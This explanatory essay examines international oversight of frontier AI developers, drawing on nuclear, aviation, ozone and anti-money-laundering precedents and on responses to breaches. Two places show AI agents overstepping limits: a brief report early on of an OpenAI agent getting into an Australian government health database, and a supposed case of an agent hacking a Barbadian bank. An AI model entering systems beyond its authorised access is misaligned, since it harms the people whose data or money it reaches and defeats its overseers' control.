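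Two days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control". He said sovereign nations should regulate on behalf of their own people, according to the same article.

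The argument for this is reasonable. Voters can remove a government that regulates badly, but they have almost no power over an international regulator. The country with the most advanced technology also has the most to lose from letting inspectors in. Trump made that point after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, later that week: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

But national regulation gives countries no say over foreign models that can reach their computers. Australian voters, for example, can't remove the government that supervises OpenAI. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government database of health statistics.

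China's ambassador, Fu Cong, proposed that states coordinate their rules and technical standards and "form a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He wants this done mainly through the UN, with a bigger voice for developing countries, and criticised "exclusive small circles" in technology. China's foreign ministry argues that no country or company can solve the problem alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

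That position is more open to multilateral oversight than the American one, and many smaller states share its main premise. It has also committed China to little so far. If the framework needs consensus, any state, including China, can block a rule it dislikes. Neither the ministry's statement nor Xinhua's Chinese-language report of Fu's speech mentions letting foreign inspectors examine Chinese developers.

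At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a much narrower agreement to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to have a channel for alerting each other to incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their statements are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "SI", for superintelligence. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

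As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An alert could help contain an accident or stop one side from mistaking it for an attack. But each side decides what to report, and nobody checks whether it has left something out. Other countries have no right to hear about the alerts.

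### The call from Barbados

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN chief António Guterres urged member states to spend no more than a year developing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. He argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because no other body represents the whole world.

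That claim is strong on input legitimacy, meaning who has a say, but it doesn't show that the UN could do the monitoring. The summit did not aim to adopt a treaty or binding rules. In another statement that day, Guterres asked states only to "begin discussions" on the framework, and those discussions could last for years. He leaves office at the end of December, and member states have yet to choose the successor he hopes will take up the cause.

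The hosts wanted more concrete measures. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country some computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

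Singapore's foreign minister has suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the one on climate change, and an international institution for technical standards. Britain offers itself as an "honest broker" and plans to make the subject the focus of its G20 presidency. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for a body with a narrower role, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The body would set standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a register of serious security incidents, which the scientists want made public eventually.

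Some officials think existing laws are enough. A few days before the scientists' letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Kratsios likewise pointed to law enforcement tools already available in the United States. Enforcing these laws first has advantages, because courts and regulators already exist and a new agency could take years to negotiate. Governments could also use talks about an agency as an excuse to do nothing in the meantime.

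But enforcing existing law doesn't give states assurance about each other's developers. China has little reason to believe an American regulator that says American developers are complying, and vice versa. Domestic enforcement and international monitoring can run side by side, and a government that had already tried to enforce its own rules would know more about what an international monitor needs to see.

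### Is the IAEA a good model?

People who want a new agency often compare it to the IAEA. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis put their objection in the title of a 2023 article for the London think tank Chatham House, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Whether they are right depends on which part of the model one wants to copy:

| | Nuclear safeguards | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **What inspectors count** | Uranium and plutonium, by weight | Chips and chip-hours, which only roughly indicate what a model can do |
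| **Who owns it** | States, or companies under close state control | A few private companies, mostly in two countries |
| **How easily it spreads** | Slowly, since enriching uranium takes a large plant | Slowly for chips, but very fast for a finished model |
| **What members receive** | Help with civilian nuclear technology | Undecided, but perhaps computing power and help with testing |

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, so the IAEA can use roughly the same threshold for decades. But the computing power needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years, and inspectors would have to watch many more and much smaller sites.

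Unlike uranium, models can also be copied. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a thief could copy in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. No inspector could then get it back. Developers of open-weight models already publish the files for anyone to download. An agency based on the IAEA would therefore have to concentrate on chips and training, before a dangerous model exists.

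Private ownership is less of an obstacle than it looks. The OPCW, a better precedent here than the IAEA, routinely inspects private chemical plants. Its members had to pass laws that make companies admit the inspectors, and the inspectors negotiate what they may see so that companies can protect trade secrets. An AI agency could work in a similar way, but only in countries whose governments were willing to pass such laws.

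The bargain behind nuclear inspections is harder to copy. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, don't have to accept full safeguards, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian facilities they offer.

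An AI agency would instead have to inspect the countries that lead in AI. A shared pool of chips might persuade Barbados or Kenya to join, but their developers aren't the ones that most need checking. The United States and China already have the chips, so they would mainly gain reassurance about each other. A government that fears losing a race would value that reassurance much more than one that thinks it is winning.

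The IAEA's safeguards also took a long time to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and it opened in 1957, but the treaty that most of its inspections now rest on took effect only in 1970. Safeguards as a whole are therefore a poor template for AI. The IAEA's division of labor would carry over better. Its professional staff investigate and report, and governments vote on what to do.

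### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues (2023) propose a different design in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own laws, and leave each government to oversee its own companies. It would work roughly like this:

1. Member states agree on minimum standards for regulating AI developers.
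2. The organisation examines whether each government has adopted those standards and enforces them.
3. It certifies the jurisdictions that pass.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and may also stop exporting AI chips to them.

Aviation and shipping work in a similar way. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, sets standards and audits governments, while national authorities license the airlines. Finlay says ICAO's common framework contributed to a dramatic fall in accident rates. The United States also rates other countries' aviation regulators, and an airline from a country that fails can't add new American routes. At sea, a ship follows the rules of the country where it is registered, but port authorities in another country can inspect it and detain it if it is unsafe.

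This avoids some of the hardest access problems, because the organisation would mostly examine laws, budgets, inspection records and penalties, and wouldn't need anyone's model weights. It also formally fits Kratsios's argument that nations should regulate for themselves. But it would still judge how well Washington does so, and a country that relies on a voluntary accord would probably fail. The Trump administration would likely call that a globalist scheme too.

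The design depends on whether the threat to close markets is believable. Suppose a developer earns 30 from customers in countries that require certification, and meeting the standards would cost it 10. If it expects to lose those customers otherwise, it should want its government to qualify. But those countries may depend heavily on the model. If the developer thinks the chance of a ban is only 20%, its expected loss from doing nothing is 6, which is less than the 10 it would spend to meet the standards.

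Some leaders want to use this kind of leverage. In a video message to the Barbados summit, President Macron of France argued that accepting the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition for access to markets. Mottley wants a cut-off switch to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados alone couldn't impose that on OpenAI, but the EU and a few dozen other countries together might be able to.

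A good regulator can also miss a serious problem. The US aviation authority was among the most respected in the world when it approved Boeing's 737 MAX, after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Certifying the United States as a jurisdiction would not have prevented this. But China and many other countries grounded the plane before the United States did. They could do so because their regulators had the skills and legal power to act alone, which few countries have for AI.

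Certification would also show only that a government supervises developers adequately, not whether a particular company had kept a shared commitment, such as one to have its model tested before release. It might also penalize a careful company whose government supervises poorly. Somebody would still have to review whether the companies in the September 2026 accord were complying.

### Splitting the work

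Since no single body has both broad membership and good access, several could share the job. Finlay suggests linking the International Network's institutes with the UN scientific panel, so that more countries have a say in what the institutes measure and how. A fuller version for a shared commitment could work as follows:

1. A multilateral body publishes the test methods and the standard of proof before anyone knows the results.
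2. The institute in the developer's home country runs the tests, because it can most easily get access and security clearance.
3. An institute from another country repeats a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model.
4. Scientists from other countries review the records and judge whether they support the conclusion.
5. The multilateral body publishes the finding, any disagreement among the reviewers, and any refusal of access.

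An institute from another country matters most when the home government is biased. Suppose the home institute finds 80% of serious failures but reports only half of those, to protect a national company. The public hears about 40% of serious failures. If the foreign institute independently finds 60% and reports them all, the public hears about 76%. If the home government denies the foreign institute access, as the United States briefly did to Britain's, the figure falls back to 40%.

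Reviewers who see only the home institute's summary can judge whether its argument makes sense, but not whether it left out a bad result. To check for omissions, they would need the complete test records, perhaps in a secure room, and some governments would refuse to show those to scientists from a rival country. Each state could be allowed to reject a few reviewers, as lawyers can reject jurors, but not to choose the replacements.

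The choice of institute would be just as sensitive. The United States is unlikely to let a Chinese institute test an American model, and China would probably object to a British institute testing a Chinese model. Singapore might be acceptable to both. It belongs to the Network, its prime minister signed the Call for Control, and its foreign minister wants the UN to take a larger role. But one small country couldn't test every frontier model, so the scheme would need several such institutes, which would take money and years of training.

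The UN panel could do some of the reviewing, but it would need a new mandate and many more staff. Its forty researchers summarise the science and can't also check the records of every major release. The Network could supply methods and testers sooner, but China isn't a member, so developers there would have no reason to accept its standards unless their government joined or agreed to use the same methods.

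This design also leaves a gap, because testing institutes know how to examine models but not how to review compliance. In the EU, the AI Office could use its legal powers to do some of that work. Elsewhere, it would be done by auditors like those the six companies in the September 2026 accord have promised to hire, who report to each company's own board.

Those companies could start to fill the gap by sending the same auditors' reports, with only dangerous details removed, to reviewers chosen by an international body. Some of their leaders already say they want international checks. At the Security Council, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for evaluation and verification systems that states could use, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*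 (2026). The companies could share the reports without a treaty, though the US government could ask them not to, as it did with sharing models with the British institute.

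## What should happen when a monitor reports a breach?

In most treaty systems, the people who find a breach don't decide what happens next. IAEA inspectors report to a board of governments, which votes, and the OPCW works in much the same way. This separation sometimes lets politicians ignore awkward findings, but there are also good reasons for it.

### Why inspectors rarely set the penalty

An inspector who knows that reporting a breach will lead to a factory's closure has a reason not to call a problem a breach. Parties may also be more open with inspectors who can't punish them.

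Different responses also need different amounts of evidence. Suppose that acting against an innocent party does harm W, and failing to act against a guilty one does harm M. If the probability of guilt is p, acting is better when

p > W / (W + M)

A response to a reported breach is justified when the probability of guilt is at least W/(W + M), where W is the harm of acting against an innocent party and M is the harm of failing to act against a guilty one. For a letter demanding an explanation, W might be 1 and M might be 10, so a probability of about 9% is enough. For a ban on sales, W might be 40 and M 10, so the probability must be at least 80%. If a monitor is 60% sure, the letter is justified and the ban isn't. A monitor that only reports can state the 60% as it is, but one that also punishes will be tempted to round it up or down to fit the penalty it has in mind.

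The drawback of separation is delay, or no action at all. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but didn't report this to the Security Council until September 2026. Even the best inspections won't deter parties that expect governments never to act.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change put the two jobs much closer together. Its Enforcement Branch screened each case within three weeks and could then make binding decisions that added to a state's obligations or removed some of its rights, as Röben explains in *The Enforcement Authority of International Institutions*. But a state could still avoid a ruling by withdrawing from the Protocol. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, did so in 2012.

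### Help first, penalties later

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, starts gently. UNEP's *Annex IV* sets out the procedure:

1. Somebody raises a case. This can be another party with supporting evidence, the treaty's secretariat, or the party that is in trouble.
2. If another party made the accusation, the secretariat passes it on within two weeks. The accused normally has three months to reply.
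3. A committee of ten parties, elected from different regions, looks for an "amicable solution". The party concerned can join the discussion but can't help to write or adopt the recommendation.
4. The committee reports to all the parties. Anyone can ask for the report, which leaves out confidential information.
5. The parties decide together what to do. UNEP's *Annex V* lists their options: assistance such as money and training, then a caution, then suspension of rights and privileges, including those on trade and funding.

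Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, studied the work of the procedure's committee up to the end of 1995. Embarrassment led some countries to report missing data. In 1993 the committee asked nine countries to explain why they still hadn't reported their baseline data, the figures from which the treaty measures cuts. Six attended, and five countries handed over the data at the meeting or shortly before it.

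Countries responded more readily when money was at stake. When the parties threatened to cut off Mauritania's funding, it reported almost immediately. Russia ignored repeated requests for its full baseline data until 1995, when it and four other countries reported that they were about to break the treaty's limits. The Global Environment Facility, an outside fund, would pay for Russia's changes only if the committee approved Russia's plan, and the committee wouldn't approve it without the data. Victor concludes that the soft approach worked better because it had a "hard" edge. That is plausible, but it is based on very few cases.

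In 1995, about half the parties had not reported their data for 1993. By July 2025, every party had reported for every year up to 2023, except for Côte d'Ivoire, which had not provided figures for one group of gases, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). Three decades of grants and practice probably explain more of this improvement than the committee does.

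The committee has also stayed fairly free of wider quarrels. Iran and the United States both had seats at the July 2025 meeting, two weeks after American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the members still agreed on their recommendations. They congratulated Libya, which the parties had found in breach a decade earlier, on returning to compliance. Later that year Israel reported that it had exceeded a limit, and the committee asked it for a plan, according to UNEP's *List of implementation committee recommendations*.

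North Korea is the hard case because the procedure relies on technical and financial help, so it has little to offer a country where sanctions largely block that help. North Korea exceeded its limits in 2023 and 2024, and the committee reminded it that the parties might stop other countries from supplying it with the chemicals. Its delegate blamed the loss of technical and financial help, and UN agencies confirmed that Security Council sanctions made projects there essentially impossible.

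Norway and some other parties wanted tougher penalties from the start but didn't get them. Victor explains that many developing countries were wary of a strong procedure because they had joined to avoid the treaty's trade sanctions against outsiders, without knowing how they would comply. Cutting off their money could also have driven some of them to make the chemicals outside the treaty. Victor advises negotiating the consequences together with the promises. The companies in the September 2026 accord have instead made promises and set dates without agreeing on any penalty.

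### A list that banks take seriously

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it with the European Commission and eight other governments. Its procedure works roughly like this:

1. Experts from other countries examine a country's laws and how well they work in practice. This is a "mutual evaluation", because the members take turns to examine each other.
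2. A country with serious weaknesses normally gets some time to fix them.
3. If the weaknesses remain and the country agrees to a plan, FATF puts it on a public "grey list", which it updates three times a year.
4. If the country doesn't cooperate, FATF can move it to the "blacklist" and call on other countries to take countermeasures.
5. FATF takes a country off the grey list once it has carried out its plan.

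Some banks stop serving customers in grey-listed countries because justifying those customers to the banks' regulators takes too much effort, even though the list doesn't forbid anyone to do business there.

Researchers disagree about how much gray-listing reduces a country's capital inflows. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, examined 89 mostly emerging and developing economies and estimated a fall of 7.6% of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $10 billion a quarter would lose $760 million by the first estimate and $130–260 million by the second. Several earlier studies found little or no effect.

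The newer estimate is probably the better guide to the effect of the listing itself, because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate that effect from what investors had already done in anticipation. Part of the penalty also outlasts the breach. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows recovered only 40–70% of the loss after a country left the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

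Fear of being listed may matter as much as the listing itself. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, notes that businesses and campaigners have used the threat of economic harm to press their governments to comply. But none of these estimates shows that listing reduces money laundering. A country could pass the required laws and barely enforce them, which is one reason FATF's current round of evaluations puts more weight on results.

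The main objection is that most countries on the list had no say in the rules. None of the nineteen jurisdictions on the grey list in February 2021 was a founder of FATF. Barbados, which co-hosted the UN's AI safety summit in 2026, was on that list. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. FATF can list non-members, so a country can't avoid being listed by staying out.

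FATF's defenders can reply that dirty money harms people everywhere and that its members are evaluated too. These points support having a common standard, but not letting so few governments write it. The same problem would arise if a few rich countries, or six American companies, wrote the AI standards that a monitor then used to list others for falling short.

### What could follow a breach by an AI developer

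| Response | What it can rest on | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Private notice to the board** | The auditor's contract | The board does nothing and nobody else knows |
| **Publication** | A contract that lets the auditor publish | Attackers learn about a security flaw |
| **Notice to governments** | A contract, or a law if the company is unwilling | The home government keeps it to itself |
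| **Loss of certification** | A contract with the certifier | Customers don't care |
| **Contract penalties** | A binding contract and an arbitrator | Companies leave, or promise less |
| **Exclusion from markets** | Law | Customers lose a service they depend on |

A monitor should be able to skip steps. In the earlier example of a testing promise, the developer released model C two days before its outside tests ended, and gave model D to six customers without testing it or entering it in the register. A notice and a plan would probably be enough for model C. Model D needs a stronger response because the false register casts doubt on everything else the developer reported. Breaches of the Montreal Protocol can be handled slowly because the ozone layer changes over decades, but a dangerous model can spread in an afternoon.

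**Private notice** is the only response that the September 2026 accord clearly provides for. It suits honest lapses such as Anthropic's missing bioweapons filters, which a company wants to fix as soon as it hears of them. It is much less useful when the board already knew about the breach. A deadline would help. For example, the monitor could publish its finding if the company hasn't fixed the problem within 30 days.

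**Publication** doesn't require a law if the company has agreed to it in advance. In Cambodia, garment factories improved faster when inspectors published the factories' names. Most findings of a breach contain nothing an attacker could use, so the usual worry about security doesn't apply to them. For example, the monitor could immediately publish that the company skipped a test it had promised. If the monitor found that the shutdown system fails when two commands arrive together, which an attacker could use, it could withhold that finding until the company has fixed the flaw, or for 90 days, a common deadline among security researchers. The company shouldn't control the date, because a flaw it never fixed would then stay secret forever.

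**Notice to governments** is useful when a breach puts people in danger. The signatories of the Paris Call promised to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and to look into a mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). If the monitor notifies only the developer's home government, that government may keep quiet to protect the company. Notifying every affected government at once would avoid this, though each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

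Losing certification hurts a developer only if somebody requires the certificate. The Financial Action Task Force's grey list works because banks fear their own regulators, but most AI customers have no such fear. Insurers could refuse to cover an uncertified developer, and governments could refuse to buy from one. A small company might not survive these refusals, though the largest developers could probably withstand them for some time.

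### How secret can the rules be?

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary federal framework for reviewing frontier models before their wider release, but the administration kept the framework confidential. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the small-government group Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, sent President Trump a letter asking him to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also signed, posted the letter on its website (ARI (2026)).

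They accepted that the government may need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but argued that it must disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation. They wrote that the framework gives the government early access to the models and the power to deny or restrict the public's access. A framework that only the largest companies have seen could also disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and Congress can't easily write good law without knowing what the administration is already doing.

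The letter doesn't show that any of this harm has happened, but its argument is still strong because it concerns the rules rather than the results. A monitor can have good reasons to withhold the evidence from a particular test, but very few to withhold what counts as passing. It can reasonably keep the exact test questions secret, for example, since developers could train their models on them. If the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government cleared a model because it was safe or because the standard was low. They would have just as much trouble judging a reported breach.

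### How heavy can a voluntary penalty be?

Companies could agree on **contract penalties** without any new law, as clothing brands did when they accepted arbitration under the Bangladesh Accord. Each developer could deposit money that it loses if an arbitrator confirms a breach. Rearranging the deterrence condition gives the smallest penalty that works:

L ≥ g(1 − p) / p

If releasing a model early is worth $500 million and the monitor catches half of all breaches, the penalty has to be at least $500 million to deter a breach. If the monitor catches 80%, $125 million is enough. Better monitoring therefore allows lighter penalties, which are also easier to enforce because American courts generally reject a contractual penalty far larger than a reasonable estimate of the harm.

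Penalties also have an upper limit, because companies can leave the scheme. Suppose that belonging is worth 10 to a company and keeping its promises costs 6, so it gains 4. If even a careful company has a 20% chance of breaking a promise by accident, a penalty of 20 cancels that gain on average, and anything higher gives the company a reason to quit. It might instead stay and insist on weaker wording, such as "aim to test" in place of "test". Lighter penalties for accidents that a company reports itself would raise the limit, as would a law that applied to companies whether or not they stayed.

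### Closing the market

**Exclusion from markets** is the heaviest response, and only governments can impose it. President Macron has proposed it for companies that don't accept the principles of the Paris Call, according to dpa-AFX. He says 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call.

The proposal would give companies a strong reason to sign, but not necessarily to comply. Taken literally, it would shut out Google, which hasn't signed, and admit a signatory that had broken every promise in the text. The French presidency's announcement of the Call included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). To work as a response to breaches, the proposal would have to require compliance rather than a signature, and somebody would have to judge whether companies had complied. The EU comes closest to having the necessary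 law. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

A sudden ban also hurts customers. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply. Anthropic didn't think the government's security concern justified this, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). Macron called the American move "strictly nationalist". He warned that nobody would buy US AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

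That warning also applies to his own proposal. A hospital that relies on a model faces much the same problem whether Washington or Brussels switches it off. The Élysée text of the Paris Call itself includes a request for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Governments could come closer to that by publishing the grounds for exclusion in advance and blocking a developer's new models before blocking those already in use. They would also need a faster power for emergencies, with court review soon afterwards.

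### When rivals agree to hold back

Competition law hinders several of these responses. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a promise by rival companies to delay their products can look like such an agreement. A common monitor strengthens the resemblance, because cartels also need someone to detect and punish members who cheat.

Good intentions are not a defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself is dangerous. The Court had also held, in a 1940 case about oil companies, that encouragement from officials doesn't protect companies, so signing the accord at the White House gives the six companies no immunity.

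On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the signing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and several executives expressing the same opinion in public is weak evidence of one. A written pledge to delay models, with penalties for breaking it, would make an agreement much easier to prove.

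Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for one. They could both be right, because whether companies need a waiver depends on what they want to agree on. Sharing test methods or reporting break-ins restrains competition very little, while agreeing not to release a model before a certain date restrains it directly.

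In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most of the antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct, and it wouldn't protect a price-fixing deal that companies had labelled as safety. But it mainly covers what regulators will tolerate. Private plaintiffs, like the subscribers who sued in September, could still claim three times their losses in court. Guidance is probably enough for test standards and incident reports, but probably not for a joint pause. Companies that want a pause would need Congress either to exempt it or to impose it on all of them.

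The monitor's design can reduce the antitrust risk in the meantime. The monitor would see release dates, customers and computing budgets, all useful to a cartel, so it should never pass one company's information to another. Rivals also shouldn't vote on each other's penalties, although companies in the Global Network Initiative do. Penalties set by an independent arbitrator under published rules would be easier to defend in court, and the arbitrator would have less to gain than a rival from punishing a company.
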